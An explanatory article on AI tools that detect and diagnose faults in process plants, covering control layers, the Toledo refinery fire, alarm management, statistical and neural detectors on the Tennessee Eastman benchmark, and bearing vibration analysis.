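# AI systems that diagnose plant faults and recommend repairs: reliability and human oversight

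## How a plant is controlled and where an AI adviser fits

Refineries, chemical plants and many factories run day and night. Computers make most of the small adjustments, and a few people supervise from a control room. An AI fault-diagnosis tool reads a plant's sensor data, machine sounds or alarms, reports that something is wrong, names a likely cause and sometimes proposes what to do. A fault here means that equipment, a sensor or the process has departed from acceptable behaviour, whether or not this leads to a failure. Plants that buy these tools have several layers of control and protection, so a tool's value depends on what those layers already do.

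### The layers of control

The physical equipment is the lowest layer of a plant's control system. Sensors measure temperatures, pressures, flows and liquid levels, and valves, pumps and heaters change them. A control loop automatically and repeatedly compares one measurement with its target and adjusts one valve or motor to close the gap. The distributed control system, a network of computers, runs the loops, records the readings and produces the control room displays.

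The same system raises alarms. As the Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE) uses the term, an alarm indicates a problem that requires an operator's action, generally because a measurement has passed a set limit. The operator watches and controls the plant from the control room, and radios field workers when somebody has to look at a vessel or turn a valve by hand.

The safety instrumented system is separate equipment that automatically shuts down part of a plant when a dangerous limit is reached. This protective shutdown is called a trip. The system's rules are deliberately simple, such as closing a particular valve when the pressure exceeds a set limit. As a backup, mechanical relief valves open by themselves if the pressure keeps rising.

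A small upset shows how the layers work together. Suppose a reactor gives off heat and a loop holds it at 80°C by adjusting a cooling-water valve, which is normally 40% open. (The numbers are invented.) The valve sticks at 40%, but the temperature stays at 80°C because the reactor needs no more cooling than that. An hour later the operator raises the feed rate, and the reaction gives off more heat. The loop signals the valve to open to 50%, then 70%, then 100%, but the valve does not move. The temperature climbs by 1°C a minute, and after eight minutes, at 88°C, the control system sounds an alarm. If nobody acts, the safety instrumented system cuts off the feed twelve minutes later, at 100°C.

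The operator has those twelve minutes to act before the trip. The trip is safe but expensive, and the restart has its own hazards. The explosion that killed 15 workers at BP's Texas City refinery in 2005 happened while a unit was starting up.

### Detection, diagnosis, recommendation

Detection means deciding that something is abnormal. In the example, there was evidence before the alarm because the loop had called for more water but the flow had not changed. Software that compared the two could have warned the operator two minutes into the rise, leaving 18 minutes before the trip instead of 12.

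Diagnosis means identifying the cause of a fault. The evidence fits a stuck valve or a blocked pipe, and it also fits a loss of water pressure if the flow meter has failed too. A recommendation is a proposed repair, inspection or operating change that a person may accept or reject. Opening the manual bypass around the valve solves the problem if the valve is stuck, but not if water pressure has been lost. Cutting the feed rate helps in all three cases. An operator who is unsure of the cause can therefore still choose a good action, but a tool that gives a confident, wrong diagnosis can steer them away from it.

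How much a tool is allowed to do is separate from how much it can work out. At the lowest level of authority, the tool only reports a problem, such as cooling flow not following the valve command. At the next level, it also recommends a response, such as opening the bypass, which the operator carries out or declines. At the third, it prepares the change and makes it once a person approves. At the highest level, it acts alone. The petrochemical company Borouge is moving in this direction with its planned autonomous control room.

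Control loops and safety instrumented systems routinely act in a plant without human intervention. Each has a defined trigger and a defined response, and engineers can test whether the trigger produces the response. A diagnostic tool, however, draws a conclusion from many signals at once, and it can be wrong in ways that nobody listed beforehand.

### Why people get the abnormal situations

*Fatal Naphtha Release and Fire at BP-Husky Toledo Refinery* (2024), an accident report by the US Chemical Safety Board, uses an industry consortium's definition of an abnormal situation: a disturbance that the control system cannot handle, so a human has to step in. Engineers can write a rule for an event they foresee, but they won't have written one for an unforeseen combination, such as three half-broken units and an unusual feed. A person then has to handle the problem, because the automatic alternative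 is usually to shut down.

The tasks left to operators are hard for reasons that have little to do with competence. They arise with little warning and under stress, and written procedures often cover only routine operation. Operators also get little practice. At Toledo, they often qualified on the crude oil unit with minimal experience of upsets, and the refinery had no simulator for its main tower. Hazard studies nevertheless count the operator's response to an alarm as a safeguard. The CSB quotes the safety engineer Nancy Leveson on the irony that companies assume in their risk assessments that operators will behave correctly, then blame them for accidents.

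### The Toledo fire

Two workers, the brothers Ben and Max Morrissey, died in the fire at the BP-Husky refinery near Toledo, Ohio, on 20 September 2022. During maintenance that summer, the refinery had replaced the instrument that measured water at the bottom of a drum. Water would now spill over into the naphtha, a light flammable liquid, when the instrument read 69%, rather than 100% as before, but nobody had told the operators. The evening before the fire, water spilled over and pressure rose downstream. A relief valve opened and shook the pipework until a small drain connection broke off at 8:12 the next morning. The refinery shut down the leaking unit but kept running the crude oil unit, which then had only one place left to send its naphtha.

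During the day shift, the pressure in the crude tower exceeded the relief valves' lowest setting 11 times. Managers and engineers met in the afternoon and discussed shutting the unit down or putting it in a holding mode, but did neither. One of them summarized the meeting in an email but never sent it. The night shift took over at about 4:30 p.m.

At 4:56 p.m. an operator cut the light crude oil out of the feed to make less naphtha, and the sudden change upset the tower again. By 5:41 the drum that collected the tower's naphtha was 89% full. To keep a compressor from tripping, the operators opened a valve and sent the excess to a gas plant that the day shift had bypassed. They did not know that the day shift had also closed the outlet at the bottom of that plant's tower. This second tower filled, and its level alarms sounded at 5:53. Closing one valve would have fixed the problem at any time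 in the next 16 minutes. At 6:09 naphtha overflowed through a gas line into the fuel gas mix drum, which normally holds gas for the furnaces.

The mix drum's high-level alarm sounded at 6:10. An operator radioed the field workers at 6:16 or 6:17 (the CSB gives both times), during a few minutes in which 55 alarms sounded. The field workers thought the liquid was a water-based treating solution, which was what the drum usually contained when it held any liquid. They drained it as fast as they could, and the two brothers eventually opened the drum to drain onto the ground. The vapour caught fire at 6:46. It was 7:04 before an operator realised where the naphtha was coming from and closed the valve.

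The drum's alarm came within about a minute, so detection worked. Diagnosis failed, and one of the drum's two level gauges made it harder. That gauge inferred the level from the pressure of the liquid column, and technicians had calibrated it for the treating solution, which was 0.998 times as dense as water. Naphtha was only about 0.67 times as dense as water, so a column full of it read 0.67 ÷ 0.998, or 67%. The second gauge, which used radar, correctly read full. The disagreement between the gauges was good evidence that the liquid was naphtha, and the refinery has since added an alarm for it. This alarm is a useful form of automated diagnosis that only requires subtracting one reading from the other.

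The refinery had no automatic protection between the open valve and the mix drum. Its safety instrumented systems protected the furnaces further downstream and could act only once liquid was already in the fuel gas pipes. In 2016 a review team had removed an automatic action from the design that would have closed the naphtha valve when the gas plant's tower was too full. During a very similar overflow in 2019, operators closed the valve in time, but the refinery added no automatic protection afterwards. The CSB concluded that an interlock (an automatic response to an out-of-limit reading) on that valve would have stopped the overflow in this accident. An AI adviser might have told the operators where the liquid was coming from, though nobody has tested one on this accident. For a hazard as foreseeable as an overfilled tower, an interlock should come before an AI adviser because it closes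 the valve even if the operators don't know the source of the liquid.

### Alarm floods and how to reduce them

Between 6:50 a.m. and 6:49 p.m. that day, the operators' console recorded 3,712 alarms, or about 52 every ten minutes. An alarm flood is a period with more alarms than an operator can read and answer, with the threshold commonly set at more than 10 in ten minutes. IChemE counts a flood as over when the rate falls below five in ten minutes. According to the trade magazine Chemical Engineering, operators can manage 10 alarms in ten minutes only for short periods, and only if the alarms are simple.

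Most of the limits that plants use come from ISA-18.2, the American standard for alarm management, and EEMUA 191, a guide from an association of plant owners. ABB, which makes control systems, has summarised EEMUA 191's main figures. Emerson, another maker, publishes a table of typical targets. According to *Chemical Engineering*, such tables are based on these two publications and in many cases copied from them.

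| Condition | Usual limit for one operator | Where the figure appears |
|---|---|---|
| Steady running, long-term average | Under 1 alarm per 10 minutes | EEMUA 191, in ABB's summary |
| Average rate, typical site target | 1–2 per 10 minutes, under 288 a day | Emerson |
| Share of time in flood | Under about 1%, over at least 30 days | ISA-18.2, in the CSB's report |
| First 10 minutes after a major upset | Under 10 alarms | EEMUA 191, in ABB's summary |
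| After an upset, "hard to cope with" | 20–100 per 10 minutes | EEMUA 191, in the CSB's report |
| After an upset, "definitely excessive" | Over 100 per 10 minutes | EEMUA 191, in the CSB's report |

ABB's summary predates the fourth edition of EEMUA's guide, *Alarm Systems* (2024), so a plant owner should take the current limits from that edition. On the night shift at Toledo, the alarm rate before the fire ranged from 24 to 281 per ten minutes.

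Monthly averages can hide a day like this. A plant that limits floods to one per cent of the time can still have 7.2 hours of flooding in a 30-day month, which is almost a whole shift. The day before the fire, the Toledo console averaged 9.46 alarms an hour, or about 1.6 every ten minutes, which is within Emerson's typical target but above the EEMUA 191 figure for steady running. On the day of the fire, it averaged 254.5 an hour. The refinery's new owner now analyses floods daily as well as monthly, and the CSB has closed its recommendation on this.

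Much of an alarm flood is repetition, which a plant owner can reduce without AI diagnosis. In the 75 minutes before the fire, six alarms accounted for 47% of the 765 alarm activations, and one of them went off 22 times in a single minute. A deadband stops this chatter. For example, an alarm that sounds at 90°C might not clear until the temperature falls below 88°C, so it sounds only once while the reading hovers around 90°C. A short time delay has a similar effect. Control systems can also suppress alarms that are irrelevant in the plant's current state, such as a low-flow alarm for a pump that someone has deliberately switched off.

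*Emerson helps Romania's largest refinery reduce control system alarms by over 95%* (Hydrocarbon Processing, 2026) describes such a clean-up at the Petromidia refinery. Engineers used Emerson's software to find alarms that chattered, alarms that stayed on permanently and the few alarms responsible for much of the volume. They then checked proposed changes to limits, priorities and suppression rules against the plant's behaviour in steady running, start-ups and disturbances. The 95% is Emerson's claim and refers to total alarm volume, so it doesn't measure how much the worst hour of an upset has improved.

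Reducing repeated alarms also needs care, because the alarms that repeat can be the important ones. The most frequent alarm at Toledo in that last stretch was for high flow from the gas plant into the mix drum, and it showed where the naphtha was coming from. Three minutes before the overflow, an operator temporarily hid the filling tower's two high-level alarms, presumably to cut the noise.

### What was on sale by late 2026

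Most of the products announced in 2026 inform or advise. In April, Honeywell released its Experion Operations Assistant, which combines a plant's past data with live readings and uses language models to warn operators of developing problems. Chevron and TotalEnergies piloted it first, TotalEnergies at its Port Arthur refinery in Texas. Automation World's *Honeywell Releases AI Industrial Operations Technology* (2026) reports that it makes predictions 5 to 10 minutes before the alarm on average. In the stuck-valve example, that would extend the twelve minutes to between 17 and 20, with 20 the limit because the rise began only eight minutes before the alarm. In September, a start-up called ControlRooms launched four AI agents, one each to detect anomalies, suggest remedies, log operators' notes and draft shift handovers. The company's press release, carried as Chemical Online's *ControlRooms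 Unveils First Agentic Troubleshooting System For Chemical & Energy Operations*, claims that its technology is in use at more than 30 plants and that the new system can deliver value within 28 days.

Other announcements describe plans. On 26 October Honeywell said it would deploy an AI platform at the Dangote refinery in Nigeria to help engineers find bottlenecks, investigate problems and weigh operating changes. Chemical Processing reports Honeywell's preliminary estimate of the benefit, which is more than $60 million a year before costs and at full capacity. The same article mentions two collaborations: Schneider Electric, NVIDIA and Hewlett Packard Enterprise are working on agents for monitoring control systems, and the software firms Seeq and Applied Computing are working on investigating anomalies. None of these announcements gives the rate of false alarms (warnings when there is no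 fault), missed faults or wrong advice, which a buyer would most need to know.

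## Detecting a fault from process measurements

How often a tool raises false alarms or misses faults depends first on how it decides that a reading is abnormal. Detection methods compare the plant's readings with a model of normal operation. That model can range from a pair of limits on one sensor to a neural network trained on months of data.

### What single-sensor limits miss

A common rule sets the limits three standard deviations above and below a sensor's average during fault-free operation. If the readings follow a bell curve, 0.27% of fault-free readings fall outside these limits.

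Suppose a pipe has a flow meter at each end, and both meters average 100 tonnes an hour with a standard deviation of 4. The alarm limits are set at three standard deviations, or 88 and 112. If the inlet meter reads 106 and the outlet meter 94, neither alarm sounds, although 12 tonnes an hour are apparently entering the pipe without leaving it. To catch this, the plant owner would have to tighten the limits to 1.5 standard deviations, and 13% of each meter's normal readings would then set off an alarm.

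False alarms also add up across sensors. A plant with 52 sensors, each read every three minutes, takes almost 25,000 readings a day. With limits at three standard deviations, about 67 readings would fall outside them on a day with no fault.

### Principal component analysis

Principal component analysis (PCA) is the standard way to monitor many sensors together. It learns from fault-free data how the sensor readings normally vary together, then measures how far each new set of readings departs from that pattern.

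The first step is to put all sensor readings on one scale by subtracting each sensor's average and dividing by its standard deviation. The inlet reading of 106 becomes 1.5 and the outlet reading of 94 becomes −1.5.

The second step is to find the directions, or components, in which the normal data vary most. Suppose the two meters have a correlation of 0.9. On a graph of one against the other, the normal readings form a narrow cloud around a diagonal line. The first component runs along that line, where both flows change together, and has a variance of 1 + 0.9 = 1.9. The second runs across it, where one flow rises as the other falls, and has a variance of 1 − 0.9 = 0.1. The first component holds 95% of the total variance, so the engineer keeps it and treats the second as noise. With more sensors, the engineer keeps more components. *Exploring Kolmogorov–Arnold Networks for Unsupervised Anomaly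 Detection in Industrial Processes* (2025), a comparison from McMaster University, kept 14 for 33 variables.

The third step is to calculate two numbers for every new reading:

- Hotelling's T² measures how far the reading lies from the average along the kept components. For each one, the software squares the distance and divides it by that component's variance, then adds up the results.
- The squared prediction error (SPE), also called Q, measures what the kept components cannot reproduce. In this example it is the squared distance from the reading to the diagonal line.

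The reading (1.5, −1.5) projects onto the centre of the cloud, so its T² is 0. Its SPE is 1.5² + 1.5² = 4.5, so its distance from the line is √4.5, or 2.12. Normal readings have an average SPE of 0.1, the variance of the discarded component, so their distance from the line has a standard deviation of √0.1, or 0.316. The reading is therefore about 6.7 standard deviations off the line, although each meter's value is only 1.5 from its average.

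The last step is to set the thresholds. If the data follow a bell curve, 1% of normal readings in this example have an SPE above 0.66, and 1% have a T² above 6.6. The suspicious reading's SPE is almost seven times the threshold. Real plant data seldom follow a bell curve, so engineers often set the threshold from the fault-free readings themselves. The McMaster comparison estimated the distribution of the SPE during normal operation and set a threshold that 5% of normal readings would exceed.

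Now suppose both meters read 114, which is 3.5 on the common scale. The SPE is 0 because the flows agree, but T² is 12.9. The most likely explanation is that someone has raised the throughput beyond anything in the training data. A high SPE is usually the better sign of a fault because it means a normal relationship no longer holds. *Explainability* (2021) reports that, in tests on a simulated chemical plant, PCA with 15 components detected 61.77% of faulty readings with T² and 74.72% with the SPE.

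### Physical models, autoencoders and forecasts

PCA assumes that sensor readings are linearly related. Other detectors model normal behaviour differently but apply the same test. They calculate what a reading should be and raise an alarm when the residual, the difference between the measured and calculated values, grows too large.

A physical model calculates the expected value from engineering equations. For the pipe, the equation is flow in equals flow out, and the residual is 12 tonnes an hour. For the sticking cooling-water valve, the model might be one tonne of water an hour for each per cent of opening. If the control loop commands a 70% opening and the meter reads 40 tonnes an hour, the residual is −30. Such a model needs no examples of past faults, and an engineer can see why it raised an alarm. However, someone has to write the equations and keep their constants correct. If a worn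 pump delivers only 63 tonnes an hour through a healthy valve at 70%, the residual is −7, and the alarm threshold has to be wide enough to allow for it.

An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses the readings into fewer numbers and then rebuilds them. Engineers train it on fault-free data and use the rebuilding error as the squared prediction error (SPE). The network can learn curved relationships, such as flow that levels off as a valve opens. *Deep Anomaly Detection on Tennessee Eastman Process Data* (2023) compared 27 deep-learning detectors that need no labelled faults, and those that rebuild their input did best.

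Autoencoders usually need more data than PCA. In the McMaster comparison, a conventional autoencoder needed over 30,000 readings, or about two months of data at one reading every three minutes, to detect roughly 90% of faulty readings. Two newer types, which learn a separate curve for each connection in the network, reached that level with 2,500 readings, or about five days of data. PCA stayed well below that level however much data it had. If an autoencoder is too flexible, it rebuilds faulty readings as accurately as normal ones, so the error stays small.

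A forecasting model predicts the next reading from recent ones, often with a long short-term memory network (LSTM), a neural network designed for sequences. The model needs long, regular records and can detect faults in timing, such as a valve that sticks and then jumps. It detects slow faults poorly because the faulty readings become the basis of the next forecast. If the outlet flow falls by 0.1 tonnes an hour between readings, a forecast based on the last reading is wrong by only 0.1 each time, even after the flow has fallen by 12 in total. In *Deep Anomaly Detection on Tennessee Eastman Process Data*, forecasting detectors came third, behind detectors that rebuild their input and generative detectors, which learn the probability of normal data.

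### Why plant data are harder

All the data-trained methods need a fault-free record to learn from, but a plant's historian (its database of past readings) usually holds years of temperatures and flows and rarely labels which hours were faulty. If the training data includes faults, the model learns them as normal. Without labels, the plant owner also cannot calculate how many faults the detector would have missed.

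Territo and Romagnoli (2026), in *Connecting the Dots*, used data from an industrial furnace that makes ethylene, with 27 variables read every 20 minutes for 90 days. Their software grouped similar stretches of data, and they chose one group as normal operation. The detector then flagged the start-up, the shutdown, a separate operating period and the noise from a faulty sensor. All four did differ from the chosen group, but only the sensor problem was a fault.

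The problem is worse when a plant has several operating modes. Suppose the pipe carries 100 tonnes an hour for half the year and 140 for the other half. The pooled average is 120 and the pooled standard deviation about 20, so the limits widen to 59 and 181. A reading of 125 during the 100-tonne mode would raise no alarm, although it is more than six standard deviations from that mode's average. Ammar Khodja, Voisin and colleagues (2026) argue in *Spatiotemporal Graph Neural Networks for Fault Detection and Structural Learning* for a separate model of normal behaviour for each mode, with allowed paths between them. Their tests used fixed operating conditions, though, so the benefit is still unproven. *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection through Mass Repulsing Optimal Transport* (2025) warns that a detector trained in one mode may not work in another.

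A control loop can hide a fault by compensating for it. When cooling water arrives too warm, the loop opens the valve further and the process temperature returns to its target. A detector that monitors only that temperature will then miss the fault. The fault still shows in the valve position, so the detector needs the control signals as well as the measurements.

A faulty sensor can produce the same readings as a faulty process. The readings of 106 and 94 fit either a leaking pipe or a sound pipe with a bad meter, and PCA gives an SPE of 4.5 in both cases. Telling the two apart is part of diagnosis and requires independent evidence, such as a second meter or the level in the tank that the pipe fills.

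Some detectors update their thresholds to follow gradual changes in the plant. Territo and Romagnoli count it as a success that their adaptive threshold did not flag the slow buildup of coke (a carbon deposit) inside the furnace tubes. Their detector also adjusts when an alarm persists for a set number of checks, so that a new operating condition doesn't stay flagged forever, but it could come to accept a lasting fault in the same way.

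### The Tennessee Eastman process

Since plant data rarely include labelled faults, researchers mostly test detectors on the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated chemical plant based on a real one. Downs and Vogel of the Eastman Chemical Company published it in 1993. Gases react in a cooled reactor to make two liquid products. A condenser, a separator and a stripper recover the products, and a compressor returns unreacted gas to the reactor.

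The simulation has 52 variables: 22 continuous measurements such as pressures and flows, 19 chemical analyses that arrive late and less often, and 11 control signals. The usual test run lasts 48 hours with a reading every three minutes, for a total of 960 readings. The fault starts after eight hours, so the first 160 readings come from normal operation and the other 800 are taken with the fault present.

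Most studies use 20 faults. Faults 1 to 7 are sudden changes, such as the loss of a feed. Faults 8 to 12 are random variations in feeds or cooling water, Fault 13 is a slow drift in the reaction, and Faults 14 and 15 are sticking valves. The original paper does not disclose the causes of Faults 16 to 20. Some versions add a 21st fault.

Faults 3, 9 and 15 are hard to detect. Faults 3 and 9 disturb the temperature of one feed, and fault 15 is a sticking valve in the condenser's cooling water line. According to *Deep Compression of Neural Networks for Fault Detection* (2021), they produce no observable change in the mean or variance of the data, and many studies leave them out. Leaving them out raises average scores, so a buyer comparing two tools on this benchmark should first check that both were scored on the same faults.

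### How many faults the detectors catch

*Fault Detection and Identification using Bayesian Recurrent Neural Networks* (2019) defines the detection rate as the share of readings after the start of a fault that raise an alarm. It also sorts the faults into three groups: controllable faults, which the control loops fully absorb; back-to-control faults, in which the loops restore the measurements but some control signals stay at unusual values; and uncontrollable faults, which leave the plant disturbed.

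The McMaster comparison used these groups and trained each autoencoder 30 times on each amount of data. Its results, rounded as the study gives them, are:

| Fault group | PCA: faulty readings detected | PCA: false alarms | Autoencoders: faulty readings detected | Autoencoders: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controllable | 7.6% | 5.7% | 4–5.5% | Mostly 4–5% |
| Back-to-control | 76% | 4.5% | Nearly 100% for the best | 2–4% |
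| Uncontrollable | 80% | 4–5.5% | Over 92% for the best | Mostly 2–3% |

The false-alarm figures are percentages of normal readings. At 480 readings a day, a 5% rate means 24 false alarms a day, and even a 2% rate means about ten.

For the controllable faults, the detection rate was about the same as the false-alarm rate, so the detectors were not responding to the fault. The study describes this as desirable because the control loops have dealt with the disturbance and an alarm would encourage needless intervention. That makes sense for a small change in feed temperature, but less so for a sticking valve, which a maintenance team would want to know about before the plant needs the valve to move.

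Ammar Khodja and colleagues included Faults 3, 9 and 15 when they tested their graph neural network, which learns links between sensors. They measured the probability that the network gives a randomly chosen faulty stretch of data a higher abnormality score than a normal one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. The network scored 0.500 on Fault 3, 0.537 on Fault 9 and 0.519 on Fault 15. It averaged 0.772 over all 20 faults and 0.816 without these three.

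The same network scored only 0.515 on Fault 4, a step change in the temperature of the reactor's cooling water that much simpler methods detect easily. A likely reason is that the researchers subtracted the average from each stretch of data before the network analysed it, which removes the change from any stretch recorded entirely after it. Data preparation can therefore matter more than the type of model.

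Fault 5 is a good test of whether a detector can find a fault that the control loops compensate for. The temperature of the condenser's cooling water changes, and the loops bring the measurements back to normal while the cooling-water valve stays at an unusual position. With 1,000 training readings, three of the newer autoencoders in the McMaster comparison detected 98–100% of the faulty readings. PCA, the conventional autoencoder and a fourth newer type failed to detect the fault.

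More elaborate methods do not always detect faults better. *Comparative Performance of Machine Learning Architectures for Fault Detection and Diagnosis* (Ammar Khodja, Voisin and colleagues, 2026) compares five detectors on 17 faults, leaving out faults 3, 9 and 15. Simple limits on each sensor outperformed its version of PCA on every fault. The best detector overall was a set of linear regressions, each predicting one sensor from all the others. The abstract reports detection rates of 80–100% for this detector, but the results show rates of only 65–70% on five faults.

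These scores are also accuracies, which combine normal and faulty readings, so readers can't calculate the false-alarm rate from them. PCA scored 8.85% on Fault 19. On a standard test run, a detector that never raised an alarm would score 16.7%, because it would be right about the 160 normal readings. To score 8.85%, PCA would have had to give false alarms on almost half of those normal readings. Either it did or the scoring was unusual, and in both cases the comparison is weak evidence against PCA.

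Wrong labels can also distort scores. *Beyond Tennessee Eastman* (Hartung, Muraleedharan and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark built on real data from a pilot-scale distillation plant. Its supporting information shows a Tennessee Eastman run in which every reading is labelled faulty, although the pressure drops only at around reading 170. If the fault starts after 160 readings, a perfect detector would score 83% on this run, while one that raised an alarm at every reading would score 100%.

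A plant owner can compare several methods on the plant's own data instead of relying on published rankings. *Smart Process Analytics for Process Monitoring* (2025) describes an automated procedure that picks candidate methods to suit the data, then compares them by cross-validation (repeatedly training on one part of the data and testing on another).

### Trading delay against false alarms

Operators also need to know how soon the alarm comes. *Integrated Novelty Detection Systems* (2026) defines the detection delay as the time from the start of the fault to the alarm, and counts an alarm before the start as false. Neither the McMaster comparison nor the two by Ammar Khodja and colleagues reports delays, and they can't be worked out from a detection rate. A rate of 92% on a 40-hour fault leaves 3.2 hours of faulty readings without an alarm. Those hours could all come at the beginning, when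 the operator most needs the warning, or be scattered through the run. Scattered gaps are common. For Fault 11, *Graph Autoencoder for Process Monitoring* (2026) found that the SPE of several older methods was below the threshold at many points after the fault started.

The pipe example shows how the threshold affects the delay. With a correlation of 0.9, the difference between the two meters has a standard deviation of 1.79 tonnes an hour in normal running. Suppose a leak of 5.4 tonnes an hour, or three standard deviations, suddenly opens. The table assumes a reading every three minutes and random errors that follow a bell curve and are independent from one reading to the next.

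| Alarm when the difference exceeds | False alarms | Average delay |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6 tonnes an hour (2 standard deviations) | 22 a day | 4 minutes |
| 5.4 (3 standard deviations) | 1.3 a day | 6 minutes |
| 7.2 (4 standard deviations) | 1 in 33 days | 19 minutes |
| 8.9 (5 standard deviations) | 1 in 10 years | 2 hours 12 minutes |

Raising the alarm threshold from two to three standard deviations is worthwhile because it removes 94% of the false alarms and adds only about two minutes of delay. Raising it from four to five adds almost two hours and prevents about 11 false alarms a year. Every delay would be longer for a smaller leak.

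Requiring several abnormal readings in a row can improve the trade-off between false alarms and detection delay. An alarm that sounds only after three consecutive readings beyond two standard deviations gives one false alarm about every 23 days and has an average delay of 13 minutes. That is six minutes faster than an alarm triggered by a single reading beyond four standard deviations, with a few more false alarms a year. The advantage shrinks in a real plant, where a random disturbance often lasts for several readings and can trigger the alarm by itself.

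A cumulative sum can also catch weak but persistent faults by adding up small deviations until the total passes a threshold. It too involves a tradeoff between false alarms and missed faults. *Fault detection and diagnosis for the engine electrical system* (2025) tested a detector of this type on a space launcher's engine. Raising one decision threshold from 0.75 to 0.92 cut false alarms from 21 to 1, but raising the thresholds on the cumulative sum led to more missed faults.

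How often a detector checks new data limits how quickly it can reliably detect a fault. The furnace detector of Territo and Romagnoli checked a new stretch of data every 80 minutes, so no threshold could have made it reliably faster than that. An 80-minute interval may be good enough for slow fouling. But in the stuck-valve example, the trip came 20 minutes after the temperature began to rise, so even an average delay of 19 minutes would leave the operator almost no time to act.

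## Detecting a fault from sound and vibration

A worn pump can keep delivering its normal flow and pressure for weeks, so a detector that uses only process measurements may miss the wear until the pump begins to fail. Vibration and sound often change earlier because they come directly from the moving parts.

### Why faults have recognisable signals

A ball bearing supports a rotating shaft. It has an inner steel ring on the shaft and an outer one in the housing, and balls run between them along tracks called races. If a small pit forms in the outer race, every ball that passes strikes the pit's edge. The strikes come at regular intervals that depend on the shaft speed and the bearing's dimensions, so an engineer can calculate their frequency in advance.

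A leak doesn't have the regular rhythm of a bearing fault. Gas escaping under pressure through a small hole becomes turbulent and hisses over a wide range of frequencies, extending into ultrasound, which is above the limit of human hearing at about 20,000 hertz (Hz, or cycles a second). In a cavitating pump, the pressure at the inlet is so low that some of the liquid turns into vapour bubbles, which collapse when they reach the higher pressure inside the pump. Thousands of these collapses at irregular moments make a crackle like gravel in the casing. Both faults add energy across many frequencies, so they are easier to confuse with other plant noise than a bearing fault is.

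### Contact sensors, microphones and ultrasound

| Sensor | What it measures | Main advantage | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerometer (contact vibration sensor) | Movement of the surface beneath it | Picks up little noise from other machines | Covers only nearby parts and needs a firm mounting |
| Microphone | Audible sound in the air | Can cover several machines without touching them | Picks up all the other noise in the area |
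| Ultrasonic sensor | Sound above about 20,000 Hz | Most machine noise lies at lower frequencies | Air absorbs ultrasound quickly, and healthy valves and vents can also produce it |

A microphone's distance from a machine strongly affects how well it picks up the machine over background noise. Suppose a pump measures 85 decibels at one metre and the rest of the hall produces 80 decibels everywhere. In open space, sound falls by six decibels each time the distance doubles. The pump is therefore five decibels louder than the background at one metre, but at four metres it has dropped to 73 decibels, seven below the background.

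The recording equipment also limits which faults a tool can detect. A recorder must take at least two readings per cycle of a sound or vibration, so one that takes 16,000 readings a second can't capture frequencies above 8,000 Hz. Many leak detectors work at around 40,000 Hz, which requires at least 80,000 readings a second.

### Calculating a bearing's fault frequency

Engineers at Case Western Reserve University made the best-known set of bearing recordings. They used electric sparks to cut pits as small as 0.18 mm across into the bearings of a small motor, then recorded the housing's vibration under several loads. Researchers have since tested many diagnostic models on these recordings, but some of the scores are inflated because they split the data carelessly into training and test sets.

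The motor's drive-end bearing is a standard size, the 6205. NSK's product page, *6205 Series*, lists nine balls, each 7.938 mm in diameter. The calculation also uses the pitch diameter, the diameter of the circle through the centres of the balls, which is usually given as 39.04 mm for the test bearing.

The frequency at which balls pass a point on the outer race is:

outer-race frequency = (number of balls ÷ 2) × shaft speed × (1 − (ball diameter ÷ pitch diameter) × cos φ)

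The angle φ is the contact angle between the balls and the races. It is close to zero for this type of bearing under a sideways load, so its cosine is close to 1.

At 1,796 revolutions per minute, the shaft turns 1,796 ÷ 60 = 29.93 times a second. The balls roll between a moving ring and a fixed one, so they travel around the bearing at a little under half that rate, or 29.93 ÷ 2 × (1 − 7.938 ÷ 39.04) = 11.92 times a second. Nine balls pass the pit each time around, so the strikes come at 9 × 11.92 = 107.3 Hz.

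For a pit in the inner race, the formula has a plus sign in place of the minus, and the frequency is 162.1 Hz. A peak at one of these frequencies can therefore identify the damaged part as well as reveal the fault.

Small errors in the dimensions have little effect. Schaeffler's page *6205* gives a bore of 25 mm and an outside diameter of 52 mm. Using their midpoint, 38.5 mm, as the pitch diameter gives 106.9 Hz. An error in the shaft speed matters more. If the motor slows to 1,730 revolutions per minute under load, the frequency falls to 103.4 Hz. Balls also slip slightly as they roll, so the software should search a band of a few hertz around the calculated value.

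### How the envelope spectrum exposes the fault

A spectrum shows how much of a signal's energy lies at each frequency. The spectrum of the raw vibration may show little at 107.3 Hz because each strike is brief and weak, while slight imbalance in the shaft produces strong vibration at 29.9 Hz and its multiples. But each strike also makes the metal housing ring at a much higher frequency. If the housing rings at 3,000 Hz, it will go through about 28 cycles, fading all the while, before the next ball strikes 9.3 milliseconds later.

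In envelope analysis, the software first keeps only the frequencies around this ringing, say 2,000 to 4,000 Hz, which removes the shaft's slow vibration. It then traces the envelope of the remaining signal, an outline that rises at each strike and falls as the ringing fades. Finally, it calculates the envelope's spectrum. Because the envelope repeats once per strike, the spectrum has a peak at 107.3 Hz and usually further peaks at 214.6 and 321.9 Hz.

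The raw spectrum also shows the strike rate, as a row of peaks 107.3 Hz apart near 3,000 Hz, but the balls slip, which varies the rate and blurs these peaks. A 1% change moves the 28th multiple of the strike rate by 30 Hz but the strike rate itself by only about 1 Hz, so the peak in the envelope spectrum stays much sharper.

### Detecting abnormal sounds without examples of faults

Envelope analysis works because engineers have a formula for how a damaged bearing vibrates. For many other machines they have no such formula, and recordings of faults are rare. Anomalous sound detection uses a model trained only on normal recordings, which scores each new clip by how much it differs from them.

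*Description and Discussion on DCASE 2026 Challenge Task 2* (Nishida, Harada and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple detector of this kind. The detector first turns the clip into a spectrogram, a grid showing the energy in 128 frequency bands at each moment. The bands are narrower at low frequencies, roughly as in human hearing. An autoencoder then rebuilds the spectrogram five consecutive moments at a time, or 640 numbers. The abnormality score is the average squared rebuilding error over the clip, and the detector compares it with a threshold.

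Averaging the error over a whole clip can hide a short noise. If a click makes the error 20 times its normal size for 1% of the clip, the average rises by only 19%. A single knock from a closing valve could easily go unnoticed, so some detectors give more weight to the most unusual moments.

Other detectors measure a distance instead of the rebuilding error. A large audio model, already trained on other sounds, converts each clip into a list of numbers that represents its main features. The detector stores the lists for normal clips and measures how far a new clip's list is from the nearest stored ones. *GenRep with Multi-Branch Dual-Channel Inputs and Adaptive Pooling* (Huang, Jing and colleagues, 2026) used this method without training on the machines concerned.

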